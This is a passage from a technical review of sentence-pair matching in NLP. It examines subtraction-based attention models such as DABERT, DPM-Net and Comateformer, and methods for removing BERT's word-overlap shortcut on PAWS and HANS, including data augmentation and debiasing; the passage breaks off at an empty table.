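The similar part, s⁺, lies along ŝ, and the dissimilar part, s⁻, is perpendicular to it. For the vectors (4, 1) and (4, −1), which stood for "hardware" and "software" in a shared context, the similar part of "hardware" is (3.53, −0.88) and the dissimilar part is (0.47, 1.88). The dissimilar part therefore contains most of the difference between the two words. A convolutional network then processes both parts, looking at runs of up to three words.

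This model used fixed word vectors. If it matched each word of the flight queries only with its closest counterpart, every dissimilar part would be zero, and only the convolutional network could detect word order. The model set a record for ranking candidate answers to questions, but its result on paraphrase identification was only comparable to earlier ones.

Tan, Wei and colleagues (2018), in *Multiway Attention Networks for Modeling Sentence Pairs*, used subtraction to decide the attention weights themselves. Their model compares the words of two sentences in four ways, one of which they call minus attention. If p is the vector of a word in one sentence and q the vector of a word in the other, the score is

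v · tanh(W(q − p)),

where W and v are learned and tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. Softmax then turns the scores into weights as usual.

Tay, Luu and colleagues, in *Compositional De-Attention Networks* (2019), dropped softmax altogether. They compute two scores for a pair of words with vectors a and b. E is a dot product, as in ordinary attention. N is the negative of the L1 distance, which is the sum of the absolute differences between the two lists of numbers:

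N = −Σₖ |aₖ − bₖ|.

The weight for the pair is then

M = tanh(E) × sigmoid(N),

where the sigmoid function squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A negative value of tanh(E) subtracts the other word's vector instead of adding it. The sigmoid acts as a gate that shrinks the weight toward zero when the words are far apart. N is never positive, so the gate cannot exceed 0.5, and Tay and colleagues correct for this by doubling it or by shifting N to an average of zero.

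Without softmax, the weights need not add up to 1, so a word with no counterpart can receive almost nothing from the other sentence. Adding this mechanism to Decomposable Attention raised its accuracy from 84.6% to 85.7% on SNLI and from 71.3% to 72.2% on MNLI. But the base model ignores word order, so the mechanism could not have enabled it to recognize role swaps.

### DABERT and the term that cancels

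DABERT gives BERT a second attention channel beside the ordinary one. Wang and colleagues call it difference attention, because its weights come from subtracting token vectors instead of multiplying them. For a token i that receives information and a token j that supplies it, they print the score as

βᵢⱼ = Σₖ (qᵢₖ − kⱼₖ),

plus a mask that hides some tokens. Here q is a query, k a key, and the sum runs over all the numbers in the two vectors. The remaining steps are those of ordinary attention.

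This formula has a problem. A sum of differences is the difference of two sums, so if S(x) is the sum of all the numbers in a vector x,

βᵢⱼ = S(qᵢ) − S(kⱼ).

S(qᵢ) is the same in every score for token i, so it cancels under softmax:

wᵢⱼ = exp(−S(kⱼ)/√dₖ) / Σₘ exp(−S(kₘ)/√dₖ).

The right-hand side does not depend on i, so apart from the mask, every token gets the same weights and the same average. If the mask hides each token's own sentence, there are two averages, one for each sentence. Either way, the channel does not compare a particular word with another.

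The norm bars around Q − K in the paper suggest that Wang and colleagues meant a distance. With absolute values inside the sum, the formula would give the L1 distance, and the query would no longer cancel. The table shows the effect for a two-word input, hardware = (1, 1) and software = (1, −1), leaving out the division by √dₖ.

| Word that receives information | Weights from the printed sum | Weights from the L1 distance |
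|---|---|---|
| hardware | hardware 0.12, software 0.88 | hardware 0.12, software 0.88 |
| software | hardware 0.12, software 0.88 | hardware 0.88, software 0.12 |

With the printed sum, both words attend mostly to "software", whereas with the distance, each word attends to the other.

A true distance also has a drawback, because most words in a sentence have little in common with "hardware" and lie farther from it than "software" does. Suppose the input also contains "learn", with the vector (−2, 0). Its L1 distance from "hardware" is 4, compared with 2 for "software", so "learn" gets 87% of the weight and "software" 12%. To pick out "software", the model would have to learn queries and keys that place unrelated words close together, or a later step would have to combine the distance with ordinary matching.

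Using the squared distance instead would hardly change what BERT can do already. Expanding the square gives

|q − k|² = |q|² − 2 q · k + |k|².

The term |q|² cancels under softmax, which leaves −2 q · k + |k|². This is an ordinary attention head with the sign of its keys reversed, plus a term for the squared length of the key. Ordinary training can reverse that sign by itself.

The paper doesn't link to code, so it is unclear whether Wang and colleagues used the printed formula or a distance. If they used the printed formula, the channel supplied a general summary of the input, and any improvement came from something other than comparing words.

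DABERT merges the two channels in three steps instead of simply adding them, because Wang and colleagues feared that simple addition would damage what BERT had learned in pre-training.

1. Each token's ordinary output a attends over all the difference outputs, and the result then attends over all the ordinary outputs. This gives updated vectors â and d̂ for the two channels.
2. A gate g, between 0 and 1, mixes them: v = g â + (1 − g) d̂.
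3. A filter f, also between 0 and 1, scales the mixture before it goes on to the rest of the model. An unhelpful mixture can thus be scaled down almost to nothing.

Wang and colleagues placed all this in BERT's first layer. That layer is a reasonable place to compare "hardware" with "software", but it is poorly suited to detecting role swaps, because the representation of "Florida" there does not yet include information from "to" or "from".

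### Subtracting after the encoder

DPM-Net, Xue and colleagues' model, compares words after BERT has processed them. The vectors it compares already contain context, which gives it a better chance of detecting a role swap.

The model first forms a vector vₜ for each position t by joining the outputs for the two sentences and transforming the result. One channel scores each word vector q against vₜ by multiplication, and the other uses

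tanh(W(q − vₜ)).

A gate then combines the output of each channel with vₜ, and another small attention step weights each channel's contribution at that position. A classifier turns the result into a label.

The subtraction score closely resembles the minus attention of Tan and colleagues, but as printed it lacks the vector v that reduces the output of tanh to a single number. The query does not cancel, because tanh is not linear. The score is not a distance, because tanh(−x) = −tanh(x), so reversing the sign of a difference reverses the sign of its score.

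For example, if W picks out the second number of each vector, then when the model computes attention for "software", "hardware" scores tanh(2) ≈ 0.96 and "software" scores 0. When it computes attention for "hardware", "software" scores −0.96 and "hardware" scores 0. In both cases, "hardware" gets 72% of the weight and "software" gets 28%. As long as a word has the same vector on both sides of the subtraction, no choice of W and v can make each word give more weight to the other word than to itself. A model can avoid this by transforming the two sides differently. Tan and colleagues use separate encoders for the two sentences, and the transformation that produces vₜ could do the same in DPM-Net.

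### A gate with an uncertain sign

Comateformer brings the mechanism of Tay and colleagues into BERT. It replaces half of the attention heads in the first layer, 40% in the second and 30% in the third with heads that use tanh(E) × sigmoid(N). Li and colleagues chose these layers after freezing BERT and testing each layer on slightly altered sentence pairs. These three layers were the least sensitive to the alterations, while the middle and upper layers were more sensitive. As in DABERT, the comparison happens mostly before the word representations reflect each word's role in its sentence.

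The paper describes the gate in two incompatible ways. One formula gives N as a positive distance, but the accompanying text and a later formula make it negative. The sign determines which words the gate weights more heavily. With the vectors (4, 1) and (4, −1), tanh(E) is almost exactly 1 whether "hardware" is paired with "hardware" or with "software", so the gate determines the weight.

| Form of the gate | hardware with hardware | hardware with software |
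|---|---|---|
| Negative distance, doubled | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| Positive distance | 0.50 | 0.88 |

With the negative distance, the gate suppresses words that differ, as Tay and colleagues intended. But when Li and colleagues discuss an attention map of the hardware and software questions, they write that a larger difference brings a larger weight, and that these two words have the largest weight. That fits the positive distance. The map may show the distance itself, before the gate is applied.

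A gate that suppresses differing words could still help the model detect them. "Hardware" would receive a strong contribution from "hardware" in the other sentence but a weak one from "software", and later layers could use the weak contribution as a sign of a mismatch. The model would then be attending less to words that fail to match, whereas the case study suggests that it attends more to differences.

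### Gains on ordinary sentence pairs

All three models improve on the BERT scores that their papers report. The averages cover six datasets for DABERT and ten for the others.

| Model | Quora, BERT alone (%) | Quora, with difference signal (%) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DABERT | 89.0 | 91.3 | 1.8 |
| DPM-Net, sentences encoded jointly | 89.1 | 89.5 | 1.1 |
| DPM-Net, sentences encoded separately | 82.6 | 84.4 | 1.7 |
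| Comateformer | 89.1 | 89.6 | 1.1 |

DABERT's gain on Quora is the largest, and Wang and colleagues averaged five runs. But scores for unmodified BERT on Quora vary between studies by almost as much as that gain. The heuristic core study, which used a different test split, reported 91.2% for unmodified BERT.

The baselines also differ between the three papers. On the similarity test STS-B, BERT alone scores 85.8 in the DABERT paper, 86.8 in the Comateformer paper and 87.8 in the DPM-Net paper. The last score is higher than the 87.3 that Li and colleagues report for BERT with Comateformer.

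Comateformer improved the smaller RoBERTa model by an average of 1.6 points over all the datasets, but about half of that gain came from RTE, an NLI collection with only about 2,500 training pairs. Accuracy on RTE rose from 73.6% to 82.3%.

Li and colleagues also list an average of 86.7 for DABERT, just below the 86.9 for their own model, Comateformer. But the individual scores in the same table average 87.3 for DABERT and 86.8 for Comateformer, so by these scores the newer model does not improve on the older one.

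DPM-Net's results fit the idea that an explicit comparison helps most where the model had none. With separate encoding, the model first compares words across the two sentences in DPM-Net's added channels. The gain was larger with separate encoding than with joint encoding for both sizes of BERT and the larger RoBERTa, and equal for the smaller RoBERTa. But BERT with separate encoding and DPM-Net averaged 82.1, compared with 85.8 for plain BERT with joint encoding, and comparing words at the end closed less than a third of the gap between plain BERT's separate and joint encoding scores.

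### Antonyms, numbers and added knowledge

All three papers also test their models on misleading pairs made with TextFlint, a testing platform that researchers at Fudan University released in 2021. It automatically alters existing test examples, for instance by replacing a word with an antonym from WordNet or changing a number.

Wang and colleagues compared DABERT on these tests with models that add linguistic knowledge to BERT. UER-BERT adjusts attention using a table of similarities between synonyms. SemBERT adds semantic role labels, which mark who does what to whom. SyntaxBERT uses each sentence's syntax tree.

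| Test | BERT (%) | UER-BERT (%) | SemBERT (%) | SyntaxBERT (%) | DABERT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quora, antonym swapped in | 48.6 | 48.6 | 50.9 | 49.3 | 60.4 |
| Quora, number changed | 57.0 | 54.9 | 53.2 | 56.4 | 62.8 |
| Quora, back translation | 83.4 | 82.7 | 82.4 | 84.2 | 87.5 |
| SNLI, antonym swapped in | 94.8 | 94.8 | 95.3 | 95.0 | 96.9 |
| SNLI, synonym swapped in | 76.4 | 80.8 | 77.9 | 76.9 | 80.9 |

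Knowledge of synonyms improved accuracy on synonyms by more than four points but did not improve it on antonyms. Syntax trees and role labels also helped little with antonyms, which is unsurprising because replacing a word with its opposite usually leaves the sentence's structure unchanged. DABERT gained nearly 12 points on the Quora antonyms without outside knowledge.

These gains are the best evidence for a difference signal, but they may have another explanation. In the TextFlint documentation, the examples for antonym and number changes are both labeled as non-paraphrases. If all the generated pairs have that label, a model can score higher just by labeling more pairs of every kind as non-paraphrases. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because DABERT also scores better on back translation, which should leave the original labels valid. Separate scores for paraphrases and non-paraphrases,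 such as those that exposed BERT's errors on PAWS, would settle the question.

The choice of dataset also affects the scores far more than the choice of model. With the same attention mechanism each time, plain BERT got 48.6% of the antonym pairs right on Quora, 52.8% on one of the two MNLI test sets and 94.8% on SNLI. A model without difference attention can therefore do very well on antonym swaps, although these scores do not separate the effect of the training data from the difficulty of the altered pairs.

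The SNLI score also conflicts with the other two papers. Xue and colleagues state that DPM-Net beat BERT by nearly 10 points on antonym swaps in SNLI, and Li and colleagues report a gain of nearly 6 points for Comateformer. Neither gain is possible from a baseline of 94.8%, which leaves room for only 5.2 points. The groups may have used different baselines or different altered pairs. Comateformer's gain may also have been measured on another dataset, because the paper's text names SNLI but the chart's caption names Quora and QNLI, a set that pairs questions with sentences that may answer them.

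None of the three papers reports a score on PAWS or HANS. The Comateformer chart includes TextFlint's Overlap test, which follows the method of HANS according to the TextFlint documentation, but the paper's text gives no score for it. Changed numbers and antonyms are minimal edits, so the evidence for these models does not show whether subtraction helps with role swaps.

Syntax seems a more direct remedy for role swaps, since a syntax tree distinguishes the subject from the object. Song, Liang and colleagues, in *Improving Semantic Matching through Dependency-Enhanced Pre-trained Model with Adaptive Fusion* (2022), add grammatical dependencies to a pre-trained model's attention. On the six ordinary datasets, SyntaxBERT, which also uses syntax, averaged 85.2 and DABERT 85.6, so the two kinds of information were about equally useful there. Wang and colleagues took these SyntaxBERT scores from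 its own paper, so differences in training could explain the small gap.

### Is subtraction responsible for the gain?

Wang and colleagues tested the contribution of each part of DABERT in the usual way, by removing that part and training the model again.

| Version | Quora (%) | QNLI (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 89.0 | 90.4 |
| DABERT with both channels, merged by a simple average | 89.4 | 90.7 |
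| DABERT without ordinary attention | 89.5 | 90.7 |
| DABERT without difference attention | 89.8 | 90.8 |
| DABERT | 91.3 | 91.4 |

Removing difference attention lowered the Quora score by 1.5 points, about two-thirds of the improvement over BERT. The remaining 0.8 points must come from something else, perhaps the added gates or differences in training. Removing ordinary attention lowered the score only slightly more, by 1.8 points, presumably because most of BERT's layers still had it.

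When a simple average replaced the gates, the model with both channels did worse than the one without difference attention. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that a model has to introduce the difference signal gently. It could also mean that much of the gain comes from the gates, which add parameters and need two inputs to select between.

DABERT's experiments don't include a version with two ordinary channels and the same gates. If that version also scored about 91%, subtraction would be unnecessary. A rough substitute is the experiment by Tan and colleagues, who removed each of the four channels in their older model in turn.

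| Channel removed | How it compares two words | Quora (%) | SNLI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 89.1 | 88.3 |
| Concat | passes both vectors through a small network | 88.6 | 88.2 |
| Minus | subtracts the vectors | 88.5 | 88.1 |
| Bilinear | multiplies the vectors, with a learned matrix between them | 88.4 | 88.1 |
| Dot | multiplies the vectors number by number | 87.0 | 88.1 |

Removing the subtraction channel hurt performance no more than removing the bilinear channel, which uses multiplication. On Quora, only removing the dot channel made a notable difference, lowering the score by 2.2 points. Tan and colleagues also measured the average weight their model gave each channel. The subtraction channel's weight was 0.12 on paraphrases and 0.17 on non-paraphrases, so it did matter more when the meanings differed. But the bilinear channel's weight rose similarly, from 0.17 to 0.23. These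 results suggest that a model benefits from comparing words in several ways, and that subtraction isn't special among them. They come from a model without BERT's layers of self-attention, so they don't settle whether subtraction helps DABERT.

When DPM-Net encoded the sentences separately, its Quora accuracy was 82.8% with neither the subtraction nor the multiplication channel, 83.2% with subtraction alone, 83.5% with multiplication alone and 84.4% with both. Adding subtraction to the model with multiplication therefore raised accuracy by 0.9 points. As with DABERT, no version had two channels of the same kind.

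Tay and colleagues tested part of their mechanism more directly. They replaced tanh(E) with sigmoid(E), which makes every weight positive, so the model can no longer subtract one vector from another, although the gate still depends on distance. On English to Vietnamese translation, this lowered the BLEU score, a measure of agreement with reference translations, only from 27.8 to 27.5. Li and colleagues made the same change in Comateformer, which lowered Quora accuracy by 0.4 points on the development set and 1.8 on the test set. They did not test a version without the distance gate, and their results for the variants they did test need checking because the QNLI and SNLI columns are identical in every row.

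A study by a separate group, Zhang, Tang and Lin, gives modest support to explicit comparison in general. They added a module to BERT that describes each pair of words by their cosine distance, straight-line distance and dot product. With joint encoding, the module raised BERT's scores by an average of 0.9 points over four datasets, a statistically significant gain. Most of this came from TrecQA, where the score rose from 81.2 to 83.7. On the two similarity datasets, the gains were 0 and 0.6 points. They did not test the distances and the dot product separately, so the benefit may not come from the distances.

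### Subtraction in later models

Later models have used subtraction for purposes other than comparing two sentences. *Context-Guided BERT for Targeted Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2020) adapts Tay and colleagues' idea to judge the sentiment a text expresses about a particular aspect of something. It keeps the ordinary softmax weights and adds a second set that depends on the aspect. These added weights can be negative, so a word that matters for one aspect can count against another.

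Ye, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Differential Transformer*, apply subtraction to language models in general. Each of their attention heads computes two sets of softmax weights and subtracts one from the other:

(softmax(Q₁K₁ᵀ / √d) − λ softmax(Q₂K₂ᵀ / √d)) V,

where λ is a learned number. For example, if the two sets of weights for three words are (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) and λ is 0.5, the result is (0.5, 0, 0). Attention to the last two words disappears. Ye and colleagues designed this to stop models from spending attention on irrelevant text, and they report better results than a standard transformer in language modeling. In *Differential Transformer V2* (2026), they subtract pairs of heads that share the same keys and values, and describe this sharing as crucial to performance.

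Differential Transformer resembles DABERT only in part. DABERT subtracts the vectors of two words to score how far apart they are, whereas Differential Transformer computes two sets of attention weights from ordinary dot products and then subtracts one set from the other. This can remove unwanted attention, but it does not measure how "hardware" differs from "software".

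## Can different training data or objectives remove the shortcut?

Ordinary training data do little to correct the overlap rule because few pairs contradict it. Some researchers have added training pairs on which the rule fails. Others have kept the data and changed the training objective so that pairs on which the rule works count for less. Adding pairs can remove most of the error on similar sentences, and sometimes a few hundred are enough. Changing the objective brings smaller gains and often causes errors on pairs that the model used to get right.

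### Adding PAWS pairs

Zhang and colleagues added the 11,988 training pairs of PAWS-QQP to the ordinary Quora collection and retrained their six models. Without these pairs, all six had scored below 40% on PAWS-QQP. The ranking score in the table's last column is the area under the precision-recall curve.

| Model | Accuracy after retraining (%) | Ranking score after retraining (%) |
|---|---|---|
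| Bag of words | 30.0 | 27.3 |
| BiLSTM | 57.6 | 52.3 |
| ESIM | 66.5 | 48.1 |
| Decomposable Attention | 67.4 | 51.1 |
| DIIN | 83.8 | 77.8 |
| BERT | 85.0 | 83.1 |

BERT's accuracy on the rare pairs rose from 33.5% to 85.0%, while its accuracy on ordinary Quora questions stayed at 90.5%.

A model that always answered "no" would be more accurate than the middle three models, because about 69% of PAWS-QQP pairs are non-paraphrases. But their ranking scores are well above the roughly 31% expected from a random order, so they did learn something. The bag-of-words model gained one point of accuracy and still ranked pairs no better than chance. It registers word order only through adjacent pairs of words, and more examples cannot make up for that.

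BERT and DIIN needed thousands of examples. With 6,000 PAWS pairs, their ranking scores rose from about 30% to 74%. The remaining 6,000 pairs raised BERT's score by another nine points, and neither model's score had leveled off.

When Zhang and colleagues tested DIIN, the improvement carried over only partly from one source of text to another. The table gives DIIN's ranking scores.

| PAWS pairs added to the Quora training data | PAWS-QQP | PAWS-Wiki |
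|---|---|---|
| None | 32.4 | 46.0 |
| Quora | 77.8 | 70.5 |
| Wikipedia | 58.5 | 92.9 |
| Wikipedia, plus 30,397 more swapped sentences | 70.6 | 93.5 |
| Quora and Wikipedia | 87.0 | 93.4 |

Training on swapped Quora questions closed about half of the gap on Wikipedia sentences, and training on Wikipedia closed slightly more than half of the gap on Quora. The models must have learned more than patterns specific to one source, since they improved on the other. But they should have lost much less performance on the new source if they had fully learned to compare roles.

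### Adding HANS sentences

McCoy and colleagues did a similar experiment in NLI. They added 30,000 examples to MNLI, about 8% of its size, using the same thirty sentence types as HANS but none of the same examples. BERT then scored 100% on all six groups of HANS items, and its accuracy on the MNLI test rose from 84.1% to 84.4%. Decomposable Attention, which ignores word order, reached only 26% on the misleading overlap items and lost 6.4 points on MNLI.

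A perfect score on familiar templates could come from memorization, so McCoy and colleagues trained BERT five more times, each time leaving out six of the thirty sentence types and then testing it on those six. These are the results for lexical overlap.

| Sentence type left out | Correct answer | MNLI only (%) | With the other HANS types (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | not entailed | 0 | 100 |
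| Prepositional phrase | not entailed | 25 | 97 |
| Relative clause | not entailed | 18 | 84 |
| Conjunction | not entailed | 39 | 8 |
| Passive | not entailed | 0 | 0 |
| Passive | entailed | 100 | 0 |
| Relative clause, with its own subject and verb as hypothesis | entailed | 98 | 20 |

BERT learned to reject role swaps without seeing that type of HANS example, which memorization alone cannot explain. But when every passive in the added data was a non-entailment, BERT went from accepting every valid passive to rejecting them all. McCoy and colleagues suggest that it had learned a new shortcut, treating any passive premise as a sign of non-entailment.

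They also tested BERT on other researchers' set of comparisons, with pairs like "the cat is more nasty than the dog" and its reversal, but with more adjectives and phrases. HANS contains no comparisons. The added training raised BERT's accuracy on non-entailments from 28% to 73% on the short sentences in this set, but only from 26% to 33% on the long ones. The smaller gain on long sentences may be because most HANS sentences are short.

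### A few hundred role swaps

*Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* (Min, McCoy and colleagues, 2020) tests two explanations for BERT's failure on HANS. If BERT's vectors lack the necessary grammatical information, it should need many examples of each construction. Thirty thousand examples might supply some of the missing grammar, but a few hundred could hardly do so. If the vectors already contain the information and fine-tuning merely fails to connect it with the task, a few hundred examples might be enough to make the connection, and even a few examples of one construction should help with others.

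Their best method took a hypothesis from MNLI and swapped its subject and object. The original sentence, such as "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos", became the premise, and the swapped version, "16 El Grecos contain this small collection", became the hypothesis. Each pair was given a label other than entailment. They did not check whether the new sentences sounded natural or whether every label was correct. For example, "The buyer met the seller" does entail "The seller met the buyer", so the method would mislabel that pair.

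With 101 such pairs added to its training data, BERT scored 53% on the HANS examples that swap subject and object. With 405, it scored 100%. Those 405 pairs equal about 0.1% of MNLI, but they outnumber the 261 pairs in the original data that contradict the overlap rule.

Accuracy also improved on constructions that the added pairs did not contain. With 1,215 added pairs, accuracy rose from 28% to 73% on all the items with misleading word overlap, and from 41% to 89% on those with prepositional phrases. Accuracy on MNLI stayed at 84%. Adding randomly shuffled sentences with random labels brought no improvement, so BERT needed examples in which word order helped determine the label.

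These results favor the second explanation, that BERT had the information but did not use it. Passives were again the exception. Inversion raised accuracy on them to only 13%, and adding passives left it at 1%. Min and colleagues think BERT's pre-training may not represent passives well enough for so few added examples to work. But BERT can learn them, since it reached 100% when McCoy and colleagues added many more passives, with both labels.

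The swaps also made BERT less accurate on sentence pairs where the overlap rule gives the right answer, such as "The tourists by the actor called the authors" and "The tourists called the authors".

### Meaning or a new pattern?

Yu and Ettinger (2021), in *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Composition in Transformers*, are more skeptical about what training on PAWS teaches. They fine-tuned BERT and four related models on PAWS-QQP and examined the vectors the models produced for two-word phrases. If the models had learned to build meaning from word order, they should have become better at telling "law school" from "school law".

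Yu and Ettinger compared the cosine similarity of the models' vectors for 410 phrases and their reversals with people's similarity ratings. Training on PAWS slightly weakened the agreement in many layers of most models. In a second test, a classifier had to identify paraphrases among phrase pairs that all shared exactly half of their words. Its accuracy was barely above chance both before and after training on PAWS, although it had exceeded 90% when word overlap could reveal the answer.

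They then looked for a clue that might let a model solve PAWS without understanding it. Some swaps move a word much farther than others. Their measure takes the first swapped word and divides the distance between its positions in the two sentences by the length of the longer sentence:

relative distance = |position in sentence 1 − position in sentence 2| / max(length 1, length 2).

Pairs tend to be paraphrases when the distance is short and not when it is long. A simple classifier given only this distance scored 71.3% on PAWS-QQP.

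Always answering "no" would score about 69%, so the distance clue adds very little and cannot explain the 80.1% that BERT reached in this study, let alone RoBERTa's 90.8%. But the fine-tuned models answered "no" more often at longer distances, so they may have used the clue somewhat.

The phrase tests also measure only indirectly what PAWS requires, because a cross-encoder can learn to compare roles across two sentences without changing how it represents "law school" by itself. Training on PAWS barely changed BERT's phrase vectors, which Yu and Ettinger take as a sign that the task is easy to solve superficially. The explanation favored by Min and colleagues would also predict little change, because a model that already represents word order only has to start using it.

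The transfer results are better evidence that the models learned something general, since training on role swaps in Quora questions helped with Wikipedia sentences, and training on swapped subjects helped with prepositional phrases. But the results on passives show that the models still don't fully understand sentence structure.

### Discounting what overlap already explains

Writing counterexamples takes work, and covering every construction is hard. Debiasing keeps the same training pairs but changes the objective so that pairs solvable by a known shortcut count for less. *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer, 2019) and *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson, 2019) both use a debiasing method called product of experts.

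1. A simple model predicts the label from overlap features alone. It gives label k the probability bₖ.
2. The main model, such as BERT, reads the full sentences and gives label k the probability pₖ.
3. During training, the two sets of probabilities are multiplied and rescaled to add up to 1, giving qₖ = bₖpₖ / Σⱼ bⱼpⱼ.
4. The loss is −log q_y, where y is the correct label. This loss changes only the main model.
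5. After training, the main model works alone.

To see why this discourages the shortcut, let zₖ be the score that the main model gives label k before softmax. The loss is then

L = −log b_y − z_y + log Σⱼ bⱼ exp(zⱼ),

and its derivative with respect to the correct label's score is

∂L/∂z_y = q_y − 1.

Each training step therefore raises the correct answer's score in proportion to 1 − q_y, whereas ordinary training uses 1 − p_y. If the overlap model gives the correct answer a probability of 1, q_y is also 1 and the main model learns nothing from the pair. If the overlap model gives every answer the same probability, it cancels out of the formula and training proceeds as usual.

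For example, 89.2% of the MNLI pairs with full overlap are entailments, so an overlap model would give entailment a probability of 0.892 for these pairs. Suppose the main model treats neutral and contradiction as one label and starts at 0.5 for each of the two answers.

| Correct answer | Pairs | Push per pair, ordinary | Total, ordinary | Push per pair, product | Total, product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
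| Entailment | 2,158 | 0.500 | 1,079 | 0.108 | 233 |
| Not entailment | 261 | 0.500 | 131 | 0.892 | 233 |

In ordinary training, the push toward entailment is about eight times as strong as the push away from it, but with the product the two are equal. Full overlap alone no longer moves the main model in either direction, so the model has to learn what distinguishes the 261 exceptions.

Under the product, the main model must also become more confident before the push shrinks. If it gives a role swap a 90% chance of being a non-entailment, the push in ordinary training is down to 0.10. Under the product, the overlap model's opposing prediction lowers the combined probability to 0.52, so the push is still 0.48.

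This works as intended only if, among pairs with the same label, the overlap features are independent of everything else in the sentences. Clark and colleagues tested a violation of this condition by adding two tokens to MNLI hypotheses. The first token, at the start, usually indicated the correct label, and the second, at the end, showed whether the first was reliable. When it was unreliable, the main model learned to lower the probability of the indicated label to offset the simple model's error. On test data where the first token was random, the main model gave the label it indicated an average probability of 22.5%, compared with about 33% if the token had no effect.

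Something similar could happen with real overlap. In about half of the MNLI exceptions, a negation in the premise shows that the overlap is misleading, and the main model can read that negation.

Clark and colleagues' solution, the learned mixin, lets the main model adjust the simple model's influence for each sentence pair. It raises bₖ to the power g, a number computed from the pair. In the experiment with hints, this brought the hinted label back to 34.5%. But the main model can also set g to zero and learn the shortcut itself. An added penalty discourages this, though Clark and colleagues had to choose its strength using the test data.

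Other methods weight each pair directly. The simplest multiplies the pair's loss by 1 − b_y, which balances the two groups in the MNLI example, just as the product does at the start. Mahabadi and colleagues' debiased focal loss uses (1 − b_y)², which overcorrects. Each entailment gets a weight of 0.012 and each exception 0.80, so in total the exceptions outweigh the entailments by about eight to one. The team's methods still improved HANS scores by up to 7.4 points.

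These methods assume that researchers know which shortcut to look for. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) avoids this requirement by replacing the overlap model with a weak general-purpose model. The weak model relied heavily on overlap, although it was not designed to, and training against it improved accuracy on the misleading HANS items but slightly reduced accuracy on MNLI. *Improving Bias Mitigation through Bias Experts in Natural Language Understanding* (2023) uses several weak models and combines their predictions before multiplying them with those of the main model.

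### How much debiasing gains

Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues compared several of these methods with their own, which needs no model of the shortcut. They trained a simple bag-of-words classifier and noted which training pairs it never learned, or learned and later got wrong. MNLI has 63,390 of these "forgettable" examples. They then fine-tuned BERT first on all the data and then on the forgettable examples alone.

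In MNLI as a whole, entailments have a higher average Jaccard index than other pairs (0.33 versus 0.22). Among the forgettable examples, entailments have the lower average (0.26 versus 0.30).

Confidence regularization, by Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych, starts with a model trained normally, which produces probabilities for every training pair. The method makes these probabilities less confident on pairs where the overlap model does well, then trains a second model of the same design to reproduce them. According to *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, this is hard to do in a single round of training because it requires a finished first model.

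| Training method for BERT | MNLI (%) | HANS (%) | Quora (%) | PAWS-QQP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.4 | 62.9 | 90.9 | 34.5 |
| Learned mixin | 84.3 | 64.0 | | |
| Product of experts | 84.0 | 66.5 | | |
| Confidence regularization | 84.3 | 69.1 | 89.1 | 39.8 |
| Reweighting | 83.5 | 69.2 | | |
| Forgettable examples | 83.1 | 70.5 | 89.0 | 48.8 |

Further training on forgettable examples helped most on both diagnostic sets, but lowered scores by 1.3 points on MNLI and 1.9 on Quora. Confidence regularization barely lowered the MNLI score, but lowered the Quora score more. Further training on the same number of random pairs raised the HANS score only to 63.6%, so the choice of examples mattered.

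On PAWS-QQP, none of these methods comes near the 85% that BERT reached with PAWS pairs in its training data. Even the large version of XLNet, a stronger model than BERT, scored only 65.2% using forgettable examples, which is less than always answering "no" would score. The likely reason is that Quora contains only about 200 non-paraphrases with identical words, and changing the objective can increase the weight of those pairs but not their number.

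Some of the gain on HANS may not come from better comparison of the sentences. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues found that ordinary BERT could already separate many HANS entailments from non-entailments, but only with a very high probability cutoff for entailment. Training on forgettable examples moved the best cutoff to the usual 0.5. A model can therefore improve its score by assigning lower probabilities to entailment, without getting better at ranking the pairs.

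Forced invalidation trains the model to detect scrambled word order. In *Towards preserving word order importance through FORCED INVALIDATION*, Al-Negheimish, Madhyastha and Russo (2023) cut training sentences into pieces of one, two or three words, shuffled the pieces and gave the results a new label, "invalid". They used as many shuffled examples as normal ones.

BERT learned to flag at least 94% of the shuffled sentences in MNLI and only about 1% of the normal pairs. On HANS non-entailments, its accuracy rose from 0.6% to 38.1% for the subsequence rule and from 2.7% to 11.5% for the constituent rule. Accuracy also rose on overlap items that are not entailments, but it fell on those that are.

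The method has limits because a model can't reject a well-formed sentence like "The lawyer visited the doctor" as invalid. It has to detect that the other sentence in the pair has the doctor visiting the lawyer.

### The neglected end of the scale

The main objection to debiasing is that it treats only part of the problem. In *Looking at the Overlooked*, Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022) trained BERT on MNLI and tested it on SNLI pairs sorted by the share of the hypothesis's words that also appear in the premise.

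| Overlap | Entailments correct (%) | Non-entailments correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 99.7 | 13.3 |
| 80% to under 100% | 92.9 | 83.0 |
| 60% to under 80% | 85.2 | 86.2 |
| 40% to under 60% | 74.2 | 91.9 |
| 20% to under 40% | 64.5 | 95.1 |
| Above 0% to under 20% | 55.5 | 96.7 |
| None | 61.6 | 95.2 |

BERT mistakes word overlap for entailment almost only when every word in the hypothesis also appears in the premise. It often does much better when the hypothesis contains just one new word. When overlap is low, BERT misses many real entailments, such as the one from "A couple sits in the grass" to "People are outside". Rajaee and colleagues call this the reverse bias, a tendency to treat low overlap as a sign of non-entailment.

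Three remedies improved accuracy on non-entailments with full overlap: product of experts, forgettable examples, and training for 20 passes through the data instead of three. None of them helped with entailments at low overlap, where the models still did badly.

BERT's low accuracy there could come from the difficulty of the pairs rather than from a shortcut. Accepting the pair about the couple requires knowing that a couple are people and that grass is usually outside. Such pairs are harder than ones that repeat the premise, while unrelated sentences are easy to reject. The need for this knowledge might also explain why debiasing did not help, since reweighting training pairs does not add knowledge about words. Either way, these methods do not help find differently worded paraphrases.

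Splitting the HANS scores by label reveals another cost.

| Training method for BERT | MNLI (%) | HANS entailments (%) | HANS non-entailments (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
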